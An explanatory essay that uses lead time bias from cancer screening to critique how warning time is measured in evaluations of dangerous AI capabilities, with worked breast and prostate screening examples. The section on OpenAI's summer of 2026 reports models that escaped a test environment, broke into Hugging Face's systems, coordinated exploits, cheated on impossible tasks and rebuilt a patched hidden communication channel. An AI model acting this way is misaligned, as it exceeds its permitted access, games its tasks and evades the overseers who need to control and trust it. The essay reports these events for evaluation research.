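# Lead time bias in early-warning tests for dangerous AI capabilities

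## What warning time is and how a test can inflate it

Evaluators use an early-warning test for a dangerous AI capability to find out whether an AI model, or one that will soon follow it, is close to being able to cause serious harm. For example, the model might help a novice make a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computer systems without a person guiding each step. A useful test comes back positive while there is still time to put protections in place. A test's warning time is the interval between its first positive result and the event it was supposed to warn of. Judged by warning time alone, a test that gives sixteen months of warning looks better than one that gives ten.

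Medical researchers learned to distrust scores of this kind. Suppose a cancer causes symptoms at 67 and death at 70. A patient diagnosed when symptoms appear survives three years after diagnosis. If a screening test finds the same cancer at 62 and treatment does nothing to slow it, the patient still dies at 70, but survival after diagnosis rises to eight years. Epidemiologists use the term lead time bias for the mistake of crediting a test with benefit because it made the diagnosis earlier, when the outcome did not change. No published work seems to apply the term to tests of AI capabilities, so the comparison is an argument by analogy, and it holds better at some points than at others.

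### Who runs the tests and what depends on the result

The companies that build the models run most of these tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve companies with safety policies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Naver and NVIDIA. Most of these policies describe thresholds of dangerous capability, and staff compare test results with those thresholds. The policies follow the logic of an "if-then commitment", which Karnofsky explained in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay release or even development to make sure they are. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lawmakers have since based California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act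 and the EU AI Act partly on such policies.

Google's wording comes closest to the language of screening. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without added protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Since April 2026 it has also defined a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels". Staff run "early warning evaluations" to judge how near a model is to a level. For each critical level they also set an alert threshold, which should flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. Enough warning therefore appears to mean enough to last until the next round of tests, which may be more or less time than engineers need to finish the protections. In its account of the process, Google gives no length for what it calls the "safety buffer".

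When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually focuses on security against theft of the model and safeguards against misuse. If the staff judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. They may also move it, or test more often, when progress is fast enough to use up the buffer between the two levels. These are reasonable engineering choices, but they mean that the date of the alarm depends partly on Google, which matters a lot when someone measures warning time from that date. In the framework's first version, Google DeepMind (2024) made a simpler promise, to run the evaluations often enough to "have notice before that threshold is reached".

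OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

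In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply that definition to Astra, a model it was still building. After several days of tests, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. More tests followed, including expert-led ones in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. OpenAI released it two days later with strengthened protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

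"Cannot rule out" and "meets" are in effect a loose and a strict threshold for the same capability, and Astra crossed the strict one 25 days after the loose one. Measuring from the loose threshold therefore adds 25 days to the warning time. In this case OpenAI acted on the earlier date, so the extra days were useful.

Anthropic leaves more to judgement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July 2026 version, lists capability thresholds but says the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed one. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The company's first policy called for tests with a safety margin wide enough to cover a sixfold scale-up. In October 2024, according to the change log in Anthropic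 (2026), the company conceded that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer. In the same update, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. By February 2026, it found it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and it called the assessments involved more subjective than it would like. Two careful teams making such assessments could date the same alarm months apart.

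Six months is also a long time in some of these domains. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Many of the tests are precursor tests, which measure abilities that ought to appear before the dangerous one. A direct test measures the dangerous ability itself. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reconstructs the usual routine for precursor testing from developers' safety plans. Evaluators work out how future models could cause harm, pick precursor abilities, design tasks that stand in for them, and try to get a model to do the tasks. If it succeeds, the developer halts development or deployment until precautions are ready. The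 routine depends on a gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability that is wide enough for periodic testing to catch, and the paper points out that nobody has a method for predicting how wide the gap is or whether it exists. Both abilities could arrive together if they have a common cause. A long warning time on past models is some evidence of a gap, which is one reason people want to report it.

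### Signal, recognition and event

Three dates are enough to take a warning time apart. The *signal* is the first test result that crosses the alarm threshold. The *event* is the later occurrence that the signal is meant to warn of, such as an incident, an attack or a direct demonstration of the dangerous behaviour. The *recognition time* is when people would have noticed the danger without the test, perhaps from ordinary use of the model or from a minor accident. Then, as a matter of arithmetic:

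event − signal = (recognition − signal) + (event − recognition)

The left side is the *reported lead time*. The first term on the right is the *net lead time*, or how much sooner the test gave notice. The second is the time people would have had without the test.

Recognition time cancels out of the right side, so the reported lead time does not depend on when people would have noticed the danger without the test. Someone who knows only the reported lead time therefore cannot tell whether the test fired well before that point or after it. If staff would have noticed a danger in month 18, the test fires in month 20 and the event comes in month 24, the reported lead time is four months but the net lead time is minus two months.

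In medical screening, "lead time" means the time between the date a test finds a disease and the date symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. Its counterpart in AI testing is net lead time. Lead time is a sound measure, but counting survival from the date of diagnosis introduces bias, so researchers who want to use such survival figures have to subtract the lead time first. The time from signal to event in an AI evaluation report is the counterpart of survival, even if the report labels it "lead time".

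The analogy is weaker in two places. Doctors can watch unscreened patients to learn when symptoms usually appear, but AI development happens once, with no comparison group, so recognition time is always an estimate. Also, a cancer grows in one patient, whereas one model may set off the alarm and the event may involve its successor or a competitor's model, so the "patient" is a line of models or the whole field.

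OpenAI's summer of 2026 illustrates how hard it is to determine recognition time. On 21 July, before the Astra finding of 7 August, the company disclosed that models other than Astra had escaped their isolated test environment during an internal hacking evaluation and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training and a long list of security work, and cited both the incident and the Astra results as reasons. Some of that work began immediately after the incident, so the company would have done it without the Astra test. The company attributes other measures specifically to the Astra finding, including monitoring all use of Astra with tools, where the earlier rule covered only training and evaluation. Only the measures attributed to the finding can count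 towards the benefit of the test, and few cases are described in enough detail to separate them from the rest.

### One test, two thresholds

In a hypothetical example of inflated warning time, the event comes in month 24. Without a test, people would recognise the danger in month 18, and safeguards take six months to build. Evaluators can set the alarm on their one test strictly, so that it fires in month 14, or loosely, so that it fires in month 8. Under either setting, staff start building the safeguards only when a second test result confirms the first in month 15.

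| | No test | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | none | month 14 | month 8 |
| Staff start on safeguards | month 18 | month 15 | month 15 |
| Safeguards ready | month 24 | month 21 | month 21 |
| Event | month 24 | month 24 | month 24 |
| Reported lead time | none | 10 months | 16 months |
| Net lead time | none | 4 months | 10 months |
| Protection gain | none | 3 months | 3 months |

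The last row, *protection gain*, is the one that matters for safety. It is how much sooner safeguards are in place with the test than without it, and it is three months whichever threshold the evaluators choose. The test did help, because without it the safeguards would have been ready only in the month of the event. Loosening the threshold made the headline figure 60 per cent larger but did not put safeguards in place any sooner.

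Net lead time rises too, from four months to ten. Correcting for recognition time removes the six months that people would have had anyway, but it does not remove the effect of an alarm that nobody acts on. For that, a fourth date has to come in, the date on which staff act:

event − signal = (action − signal) + (recognition − action) + (event − recognition)

With the strict threshold this reads 10 = 1 + 3 + 6, and with the loose one 16 = 7 + 3 + 6. The extra six months were all spent waiting. The middle term equals the protection gain if safeguards take the same time to build with or without the test, and it does not include the date of the signal. An earlier signal can raise the protection gain only if it leads staff to act sooner or work faster. If staff had started in month 8, the safeguards would have been ready in month 14 and the gain would have been ten months.

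### Is early notice worth having for its own sake?

The obvious objection is that a warning is supposed to give notice, and the test in month 8 did. If staff then failed to act on the result for seven months, the fault is theirs. Anyone who grades tests by protection gain will mark down a good test because management was slow.

Net lead time is the fairer measure for choosing between two tests, provided that both raise false alarms at similar rates. But developers and regulators want to know whether testing makes anyone safer, and even a good test does that only if it changes a decision.

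The objection can be pushed further, because early notice may be useful before anyone formally acts on it. Karnofsky notes that if-then commitments exist for protections that need a lot of advance preparation and sometimes invention, such as securing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against determined thieves. Suppose the alarm in month 8 prompts a few engineers to do groundwork, so that the safeguards take four months from the confirming result rather than six. They are then ready in month 19, and the protection gain is five months. Notice can also keep a choice open. Suppose the engineers discover in month 12 that the safeguards will take nine months to build. Under the loose threshold they already have an alarm, and if they start at once they finish in month 21. Under the strict one they have no alarm until month 14, so the earliest finish is month 23. With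 no test they start in month 18 and finish in month 27, three months after the event. Like insurance, the option to start early has some value even if the surprise never comes.

So early notice has value when it changes what people do or keeps an option open. An evaluator can describe evidence of either, such as a budget, a half-built safeguard, or a named person with the authority to start work. People outside the company may use the notice too, and OpenAI gave transparency with the public and with security researchers as its reason for announcing the Astra result so early. But the objection does not justify counting months alone. A looser threshold gives earlier alarms, but it will also trigger them for models that never come near the danger, and staff who have sat through several false alarms may well respond more slowly to the next one.

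Early notice helped OpenAI very little in the Hugging Face incident. CSIS, citing one timeline of the incident, reports that weeks beforehand some of OpenAI's models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI discovered this when the activity caused an outage, then patched the immediate holes and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, and they later used it while breaking into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The first sign was an outage and not a test result, but counting from that sign to the incident would still give OpenAI weeks of warning.

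### Other ways the interval misleads

A late response is only one source of error. An alarm about an ability that would never have led to harm (overdiagnosis, in medical terms) has no event to count to, so an analyst who averages only over alarms that ended in an event will silently drop it. Periodic tests catch slowly developing dangers more often than fast ones (length bias), which weights the average warning time toward dangers that left the most time to respond. If the event has not happened by the time somebody writes the report, or happened at an unknown point between two model releases, the interval is censored and the report can give only a bound or a range. The choice of event matters as much as the choice of threshold. Counted from 7 August, the warning time for Astra was 25 days before OpenAI's own confirmation, but there is no figure for warning before an attack using the model,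 because OpenAI has described no such attack. In a back-test, evaluators run early and later tests on the same past models to see which fires first. They can obtain almost any lead time they like by tuning the threshold after they know the dates. If a warning leads people to build safeguards that prevent the attack, there is no interval to measure, so the warnings with a measured lead time will tend to be those that did not prevent the event.

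## Breast cancer screening: subtracting lead time from survival

Recognition time, the date when people would have noticed a danger without the test, is the hardest date in the calculation to find. Cancer researchers have the same problem, because once a mammogram (a breast X-ray) has revealed a tumour and a surgeon has removed it, nobody can learn when the woman would have noticed a lump. Researchers have been estimating that date since the 1960s, and cancer registries now hold enough cases for them to measure how much their results depend on the estimate.

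### The New York trial and the first estimates

The problem arose with one of the first large mammography programmes, a trial by the Health Insurance Plan of Greater New York. Zelen and Feinleib cited the programme in their 1969 paper on the theory of screening. *Fitting a Model of the Mortality Reductions* (Hanley, Liu and Saarela, 2016) reproduces that paper's opening page. In Zelen and Feinleib's model, a person has no disease, "pre-clinical" disease that a test can find but that causes no symptoms, or clinical disease. They linked the possible benefit of screening to lead time, but warned that for nearly all chronic diseases they knew of no unambiguous evidence that earlier detection had improved the outlook.

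The time a tumour spends in the pre-clinical state is its *sojourn time*. Lead time is whatever remains of the sojourn when the test finds the tumour. In 1968 Hutchison and Shapiro used early results from a screening trial to put the average sojourn at 20 months. If every tumour had the same sojourn time, they reasoned, a single round of screening would gain half of that, or 10 months, because on average it would catch tumours halfway through. If sojourn times vary, the gain is larger. For a mean sojourn m with variance v, the average is:

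mean lead time = m/2 + v/(2m)

The second term comes from length bias. Suppose half of all tumours have a sojourn of 10 months and the other half have one of 30 months. The mean is still 20, but on any given day three quarters of detectable tumours are slow ones, because they stay detectable three times as long. The slow tumours give 15 months of lead time on average and the fast ones 5, so the overall average is 12.5 months. This arithmetic assumes that new cases arise at a steady rate and that the test misses no detectable tumours.

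Most later researchers assume that sojourn times follow an exponential distribution, which means that a tumour is equally likely to start causing symptoms in any month, however long it has been there. The variance is then m², and the formula gives a mean lead time of m. The Italian screening study *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* relies on this equality. With a mean sojourn of 20 months, the mean lead time would be 20 months instead of 10, a difference due entirely to the assumed shape of the distribution.

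### How the Duffy correction works

Duffy and colleagues proposed the most widely used correction in 2008. *Assessing the impact of early detection biases on breast cancer survival* (Roso-Llorach, Forné and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers estimate the expected lead time for each woman whose cancer was found by screening and subtract it from her survival time. The estimate uses only two numbers, how long researchers have followed her (t) and the rate at which tumours pass from pre-clinical to clinical (λ). The mean sojourn time in the pre-clinical state is 1/λ.

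Take a woman who is still alive t years after screening found her cancer, and suppose that without screening her symptoms would have appeared after L years. If L is less than t, then L of those t years are extra. If L is greater than t, she would have no diagnosis even now, and all t years are extra. The extra follow-up is therefore the smaller of L and t. The chance that symptoms would still be absent after s years is e^(−λs), and integrating that chance from 0 to t gives the average:

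expected extra follow-up, woman alive at t = (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

If she died of breast cancer at t, the tumour must have caused symptoms before then, so L cannot exceed t. Her expected lead time is the mean of the same exponential distribution cut off at t:

expected extra follow-up, death from breast cancer at t = 1/λ − t·e^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λt))

A woman who dies of something else gets the first formula, since her tumour might not have caused symptoms by then.

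With a mean sojourn of 4 years, λ is 0.25. After 10 years, e^(−2.5) is about 0.082. For a woman who is still alive, the subtraction is 0.918/0.25, or about 3.7 years, which leaves 6.3. For a woman who died of breast cancer at 10 years it is 4 − 0.9, or about 3.1 years, which leaves 6.9. The same formulas give the other rows of this table:

| Years since screening found the cancer | Years to subtract if alive | Years to subtract if she died of breast cancer |
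|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The correction removes the largest share of survival time when follow-up is short. If a woman is alive two years after diagnosis, only about five months of that time count as survival after the correction. A study with a few years of data can therefore lose most of its apparent survival.

In *Method of primary breast cancer detection and the disease-free interval* (2023), de Munck, Eijkelboom and colleagues tracked recurrence in 6,215 women diagnosed in the Netherlands in 2005. After ten years, 84.5 per cent of the women with screen-detected cancer had had no recurrence, against 75.1 per cent of the others. Assuming a mean sojourn of 4.3 years, correcting for lead time reduces ten recurrence-free years after a screening diagnosis to 6.1. At 6.1 years the figures were 84.7 and 80.6 per cent. The gap fell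 from 9.4 percentage points to 4.1 because the correction moved the comparison to an earlier date, when fewer of the other women had relapsed.

In the English West Midlands, correcting for lead time removed less of the survival difference. Allgood, Duffy and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining the difference in prognosis between screen-detected and symptomatic breast cancers*, studied 19,411 women and subtracted an average of 3 years from the survival of those with screen-detected cancer. This lowered their ten-year survival from 85.5 to 79.3 per cent, still well above the 62.8 per cent for women diagnosed through symptoms. Differences in tumour size and in spread to the lymph nodes accounted for almost all of the remaining gap.

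The formula for women who died ignores how long women usually live after symptoms appear. If most deaths from a type of cancer come two or three years after the first symptoms, a woman who died ten years after screening probably had a lead time of seven or eight years, so subtracting 3.1 years is too little. Using an average also ignores how much lead time varies between patients. To account for this variation, Woods, Rachet and colleagues drew ten random lead times for each woman around her expected value and combined the ten sets of results in *Are international differences in breast cancer survival between Australia and England*.

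### The German registry study, step by step

*Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany* (2024), by Schumann, Hadwiger and colleagues, shows most clearly how much each correction changes the results. They used the cancer registry of Schleswig-Holstein, a state of 2.9 million people where doctors must by law report cancer cases. They studied 32,169 women diagnosed between 2000 and 2022 at ages 50 to 69, when Germany invites women for a mammogram every two years. Screening found 9,329 of the cancers, and symptoms led to the diagnosis of 2,334. For most of the other women, either the registry did not record how the cancer was detected, or it was found through self-examination or some other early check.

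The outcome was death from any cause, and half the women had at least 8.3 years of follow-up. Nine per cent of the screen-detected group died, compared with 39 per cent of the symptomatic group. The researchers measured the difference between the groups with a hazard ratio, which is the death rate in the screen-detected group divided by the death rate in the symptomatic group. A ratio below 1 means the death rate was lower in the screen-detected group.

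| Correction | Mean sojourn time assumed | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.23 |
| Stage, grade and age only | none | 0.50 |
| Lead time only | 3.7 years (ages 50–59), 3.9 years (ages 60–69) | 0.36 |
| Lead time, stage, grade and age | 3.7 and 3.9 years | 0.84 |
| Lead time, stage, grade and age | 2.5 and 3.1 years | 0.73 |
| Lead time, stage, grade and age | 4.6 years | 0.90 |

Without correction, women with screen-detected cancer died at less than a quarter of the rate of women whose cancer was found in other ways. After both corrections, the difference was 16 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 25 per cent.

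Mammography is supposed to save lives by finding cancers at an earlier stage. The 0.84 is adjusted for stage, which removes that benefit along with some of the bias, so it does not measure the benefit of screening. Schumann and colleagues were looking for other things that might help women whose cancer is found by screening, such as better care. They note that their 10 to 27 per cent is in line with the 19 per cent fall in mortality in a 2013 review of randomised trials. But the trials count lives saved by earlier diagnosis, which the adjustment removes, so the match may be a coincidence.

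The two corrections also overlap. A tumour found earlier is usually smaller, so adjusting for stage already removes part of the lead time, and a researcher may then subtract that part again. Allgood and colleagues sorted tumours into ten narrow groups by size, grade and lymph node status. In some groups, corrected survival was worse for screen-detected cancers than for symptomatic ones, and they suspected over-adjustment.

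Correcting for lead time alone gives 0.36. That figure still includes the stage benefit, but also the effects of length bias and of any difference in health or income between women who attend screening and women who don't. Length bias can be as large as lead time bias. *A stochastic model for calibrating the survival benefit* reports that, in Swedish data, an apparent 57 per cent reduction in breast cancer deaths fell to 30 per cent after correction. Lead time accounted for about 12 points of the difference and length bias for about 15.

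### A quantity nobody can observe

The last three rows of the German table use the same women and statistical model. Only the sojourn time differs, and it moves the ratio from 0.73 to 0.90. With the longest sojourn time, 4.6 years, the confidence interval runs from 0.80 to 1.01, which just includes 1, or no difference. Yet Schumann and colleagues consider this estimate of sojourn time the most applicable to their population. It comes from Dutch women of the same ages, invited at the same two-year interval, after the change to digital mammography.

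Better data on the same patients would not solve this problem, because doctors can observe a sojourn time only by finding a tumour and leaving it untreated until it causes symptoms. Cheung, Hutton and Brettschneider (2017), in *Review of sojourn time calculation models used in breast cancer screening*, explain why this would be unethical, and why patients who refuse treatment or are too ill for it are a poor substitute. They also found that researchers disagree about when a sojourn ends. Some end it when a woman could first notice symptoms and others when a doctor diagnoses the cancer, so a woman who waits three months to see a doctor has a sojourn three months longer under the second definition.

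The sojourn time starts when the test can first detect the tumour, so a more sensitive mammogram can lengthen it even though the tumour grows at the same rate. An estimate made with older equipment may therefore be wrong for newer equipment, yet many breast cancer studies still use sojourn times published in 2000. In AI testing, a looser alarm threshold also lengthens the sojourn time.

### One sojourn time for every tumour

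The exponential assumption causes a more specific error. Under it, symptoms are equally likely to appear in any month, so a woman with a 5-millimetre tumour and a woman with a 40-millimetre tumour have the same expected wait. But the larger tumour is probably close to being noticed, so the formula subtracts too much from the second woman's survival and makes screening look worse for her than it was. Schumann and colleagues cite a comparison on Swedish data in which the assumption made little difference to the overall result but over-corrected for large tumours. They suspect the assumption pushed their own ratios too close to 1.

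A method by Abrahamsson and colleagues replaces the single sojourn time with a model of how tumours grow. *Tumour Growth Models of Breast Cancer for Evaluating Early Detection* (Strandberg, Abrahamsson and colleagues, 2023) describes this family of models. In these models, a tumour's volume grows exponentially, at a rate that differs from woman to woman. The chance that the tumour causes symptoms at a given moment is proportional to its volume, and the chance that a mammogram detects it rises with its diameter. The researchers use the model to derive a lead time distribution for each woman from the size of her tumour, her earlier screening results and the density of her breasts. Lead times are longer for smaller tumours.

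Tomšič, Zadnik and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme*. They drew a lead time for each woman with a screen-detected cancer. The median was 1.23 years, and the middle half ranged from 0.48 to 2.53 years. An exponential distribution with a mean of 4 years has a median of 2.8, more than twice as long. The growth rates came from Swedish women, so the Slovenian figures depend on the assumption that tumours grow and come to notice in the same way in both countries.

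Slovenia introduced screening region by region from 2008, so for about a decade some women received invitations and others did not. Tomšič and colleagues compared all cancer patients who had been invited, including those who never attended, with all those who had not been invited. Both groups should contain a similar mix of fast and slow tumours, so length bias should not distort the comparison. After adjusting for lead time and for differences between the groups, they estimated that ten-year survival was 4.3 percentage points higher among invited patients. That amounts to 22 deaths avoided per 100,000 women invited.

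In *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, Vratanar and Pohar Perme (2026) estimate lead time without a growth model, using a method they call MOCCI. They start with the number of cancers per woman in the group not invited to screening, counted separately for each age and calendar year. For the cancers that screening found in the invited group, they assume a distribution of lead times and calculate when doctors would have diagnosed those cancers without screening. They then adjust the distribution until the cancer rates in the two groups match as closely as possible.

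The result depends heavily on whether we assume that every tumour would eventually have caused symptoms. With that assumption, the mean lead time is 3.8 years, close to the figures that researchers usually put into the Duffy formula. Without it, the best fit is that 30 per cent of screen-detected cancers would never have caused symptoms, and the mean lead time for the rest drops to 1.8 years, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 2.9. The second model fits the data clearly better, because the invited women had more cancers than the others, and if every tumour progresses, only a longer lead time can account for the surplus.

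For a woman whose cancer would have progressed and who is alive after ten years, the change cuts the Duffy subtraction from 3.6 years to 1.8. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1.8 years has a median of about 1.25 years, almost the same as the 1.23 from the growth model. This agreement is encouraging because one method uses tumour sizes and the other uses counts of cases, but it is not strong confirmation, because both use Slovenian screening data and only the MOCCI analysis includes non-invasive tumours.

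### Cases, natural history and a comparison group

Vratanar and Pohar Perme found in simulations that their method typically needs a few thousand cancers in each group to give stable results. They had 4,285 cancers among invited women and 10,801 among the other women, and the interval around their estimate of 1.8 years is still wide. The Duffy formula seems to need much less data, only a follow-up time and a published sojourn time, but other researchers first had to estimate the sojourn time from a large screening programme.

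Researchers also have to know that small tumours become large ones, that large ones cause symptoms, and roughly how fast this happens. The MOCCI result shows why the first of these matters. If a third of cases may never progress, a formula that assumes they all do gives a misleading lead time for the others.

The untested group is the hardest of these requirements to replace, and having one can make it unnecessary to subtract lead time. In a randomised trial, researchers can count deaths among all the women they invited and all those they did not, starting from the day of the invitation. Because the count doesn't start at diagnosis, an earlier diagnosis doesn't lengthen anyone's measured survival. A review of nine trials, cited by Strandberg and colleagues, found that mortality from breast cancer was about 20 per cent lower among invited women aged 50 to 70. Such counts can take decades,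 so researchers use survival and its corrections in the meantime. Slovenia no longer had an untested group once its programme covered the whole country, so for 2019 to 2021 Tomšič and colleagues had to use a model to predict how women would have fared without an invitation.

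## Prostate and multi-cancer blood tests: what lead time leaves out

Estimates of lead time in breast screening vary because researchers assume different sojourn times. Estimates for prostate screening vary for this reason and because researchers define lead time differently. Doctors screen for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level in the blood often rises when there is a tumour. In *Lead time and overdiagnosis in prostate-specific antigen screening*, Draisma, Etzioni and colleagues (2009) found that published estimates of average lead time ranged from 3 to 12 years. Estimates of overdiagnosis, the share of screen-detected cancers that doctors would never have diagnosed without the test, ranged from 25 to more than 80 per cent.

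### Three ways to count the same years

A PSA test may find a tumour in a man who dies of something else before the tumour would have caused symptoms. Researchers then have to decide what counts as his lead time. Suppose a test finds cancer in four men aged 65. The last three columns give each man's lead time in years under three definitions.

| | Age when symptoms would appear | Age at death from another cause | Count only cancers that would have surfaced | Count all, stop at death | Count all, ignore other deaths |
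|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man A | 69 | 80 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Man B | 73 | 82 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Man C | 80 | 75 | left out | 10 | 15 |
| Man D | 86 | 71 | left out | 6 | 21 |
| Mean | | | 6 | 7 | 12 |

The mean doubles from the first definition to the third, although the men, the tumours and the test are the same. Draisma, Boer and colleagues (2003) reported lead times under the first two definitions in *Lead Times and Overdetection Due to Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening*. Stopping the count at death measures how many years men live with a diagnosis. Leaving out men C and D allows a comparison with studies of stored blood, which start from patients whose cancer did surface. The third definition describes the tumours rather than the patients, because it includes years after the patient would have died.

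For the 2009 paper, three research groups each fitted their own model to US registry data on men aged 54 to 80 from 1985 to 2000. The models gave similar lead times when they used the same definition of lead time, but the results changed with the definition. For cancers that would have surfaced without screening, the models' mean lead times ranged from 5.4 to 6.9 years. Estimates of overdiagnosis ranged from 23 to 42 per cent of all screen-detected cancers.

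The estimates also depended on the population. One of the models, first fitted to data from a trial in Rotterdam, had given a mean lead time of 7.9 years and 66 per cent overdiagnosis. Fitted to the US data, it gave 6.9 years and 42 per cent. The lead times differ by only a year, but 34 of every 100 detected cancers would ever have surfaced in Rotterdam, compared with 58 in the United States. *Overestimated lead times in cancer screening* (Zahl, Jørgensen and Gøtzsche, 2013) reports that published estimates for breast screening also vary widely, from 1 to 7 years for lead time and from 0 to 75 per cent for overdiagnosis.

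An AI evaluator who averages warning time only over alarms that ended in an incident is using the first definition.

### Cancers that would never have surfaced

A cancer is overdiagnosed if its remaining sojourn time is longer than the patient's remaining life. The tumour may hardly be growing, or the patient may be old or ill. Draisma and Boer's paper cites autopsies that found tumours in 20 to 50 per cent, depending on age, of men who had died without prostate symptoms. A sensitive test can therefore find many tumours that have caused no symptoms. The first round of screening in Rotterdam found about 54 cancers per 1,000 men, while doctors diagnosed 3.2 per 1,000 a year in the unscreened group. At that rate, ordinary diagnosis would take about 17 years to find as many.

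Those 17 years are an unreliable estimate of the lead time. *A note on the catch-up time method* (Draisma and Rosmalen, 2013) showed that even a refined version of the calculation, which allows for cancer becoming more common with age, gives biased estimates of sojourn time. Overdiagnosis adds to the bias, because the unscreened group never catches up on tumours that never cause symptoms, and the calculation counts the shortfall as extra years of warning.

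Overdiagnosis can rise or fall as lead time increases. In the Rotterdam model, a single test at age 55 gives a mean lead time of 12.3 years and overdiagnoses 27 per cent of the cancers it finds. At 75 the mean lead time is only 6.0 years, but overdiagnosis is 56 per cent, because older men are more likely to die of something else first. Within a given group of patients, however, overdiagnosis rises with lead time, because a longer lead time leaves more time to die of other causes. *Impact of patients' age and comorbidities on prostate cancer overdiagnosis* put the median probability of overdiagnosis at 7 per cent for a lead time of 5 years, 27 per cent for 10 years and 41 per cent for 15.

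Overdiagnosis also improves survival figures without saving anyone. In the Rotterdam model, testing every four years from age 55 to 67 raises the number of men diagnosed with prostate cancer in their lifetime from 64 to 106 per 1,000. Suppose the disease kills 32 men per 1,000 with or without screening. The share of patients who die of it then falls from 50 to 30 per cent, because the 42 extra patients were never going to die of it. Subtracting lead time does not correct for this, because those 42 would never have had symptoms.

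Those 42 men may be worse off. Among Rotterdam trial patients whose prostate had been removed, 80 to 90 per cent reported erectile dysfunction and 39 to 49 per cent reported urinary incontinence.

### Yearly tests and fast tumours

Length bias would remain even if every tumour eventually caused symptoms. Suppose 200 people develop tumours, spread evenly over the year. Half the tumours are fast and stay detectable for 3 months before symptoms, and half are slow and stay detectable for 36 months. Everyone is tested once a year, and the test never misses a detectable tumour. Testing finds all 100 slow tumours but only about 25 of the 100 fast ones, because a yearly test has a one in four chance of falling within a 3-month window.

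| | Fast tumours | Slow tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Found by the yearly test | 25 | 100 |
| Found through symptoms | 75 | 0 |
| Mean lead time if the test finds them | 1.5 months | 30 months |

Four fifths of the tumours the test finds are slow-growing, and all those found through symptoms are fast-growing. Suppose that patients live 2 years after symptoms if the tumour is fast-growing and 10 years if it is slow-growing, and that treatment makes no difference. Counting survival from the date of symptoms removes lead time completely. Even so, patients whose tumours were found by the test live 8.4 years on average, while those whose tumours were found through symptoms live 2.

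Choosing a test schedule by its average lead time can also mean choosing the worse schedule. The yearly test finds 125 of the 200 tumours, with an average lead time of about 24 months. If everyone has a test every three months instead, the test finds all 200, and the average falls to 18 months. Nobody gets less warning than before (provided the old test date is still one of the four), and 75 people with fast tumours get some warning instead of none. The average falls because it now includes their short lead times.

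Real prostate tumours show the same pattern, though the difference is smaller. *A model of the natural history of screen-detected prostate cancer* predicts that testing every two years gives 9.9 to 14.1 years of lead time for the least aggressive grades and 5.0 to 6.0 years for the most aggressive.

### One starting date for everyone

As in breast screening, a randomised trial avoids lead time bias by counting time from the day of randomisation in both groups. Randomisation also gives both groups a similar mix of fast and slow tumours. If researchers divide deaths by all participants, rather than only those diagnosed, overdiagnosed cancers cannot lower the death rate.

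The results of two large trials of PSA screening, one European and one American, had seemed to conflict. Tsodikov, Gulati and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling the Effects of Screening on Prostate Cancer Mortality*, concluded that both are compatible with screening reducing deaths from prostate cancer, once the analysis allows for differences in how the trials were run. They used mean lead time to measure how intensively each group had been screened, and deaths from prostate cancer to measure the benefit.

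NHS-Galleri, a trial in England's National Health Service, applied the same design to a much broader test. Tumours shed DNA into the blood, and the Galleri test, made by the US company GRAIL, checks that DNA for chemical marks that many cancers share. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the first results. Staff took blood from 142,250 people, aged 50 to 77 when invited, and asked them to return for two more yearly samples. A laboratory tested the samples from a randomly chosen half and stored the rest. Participants heard a result only if it was positive. GRAIL paid for the trial and was responsible for its design and analysis, working with a Cancer Research UK trials unit.

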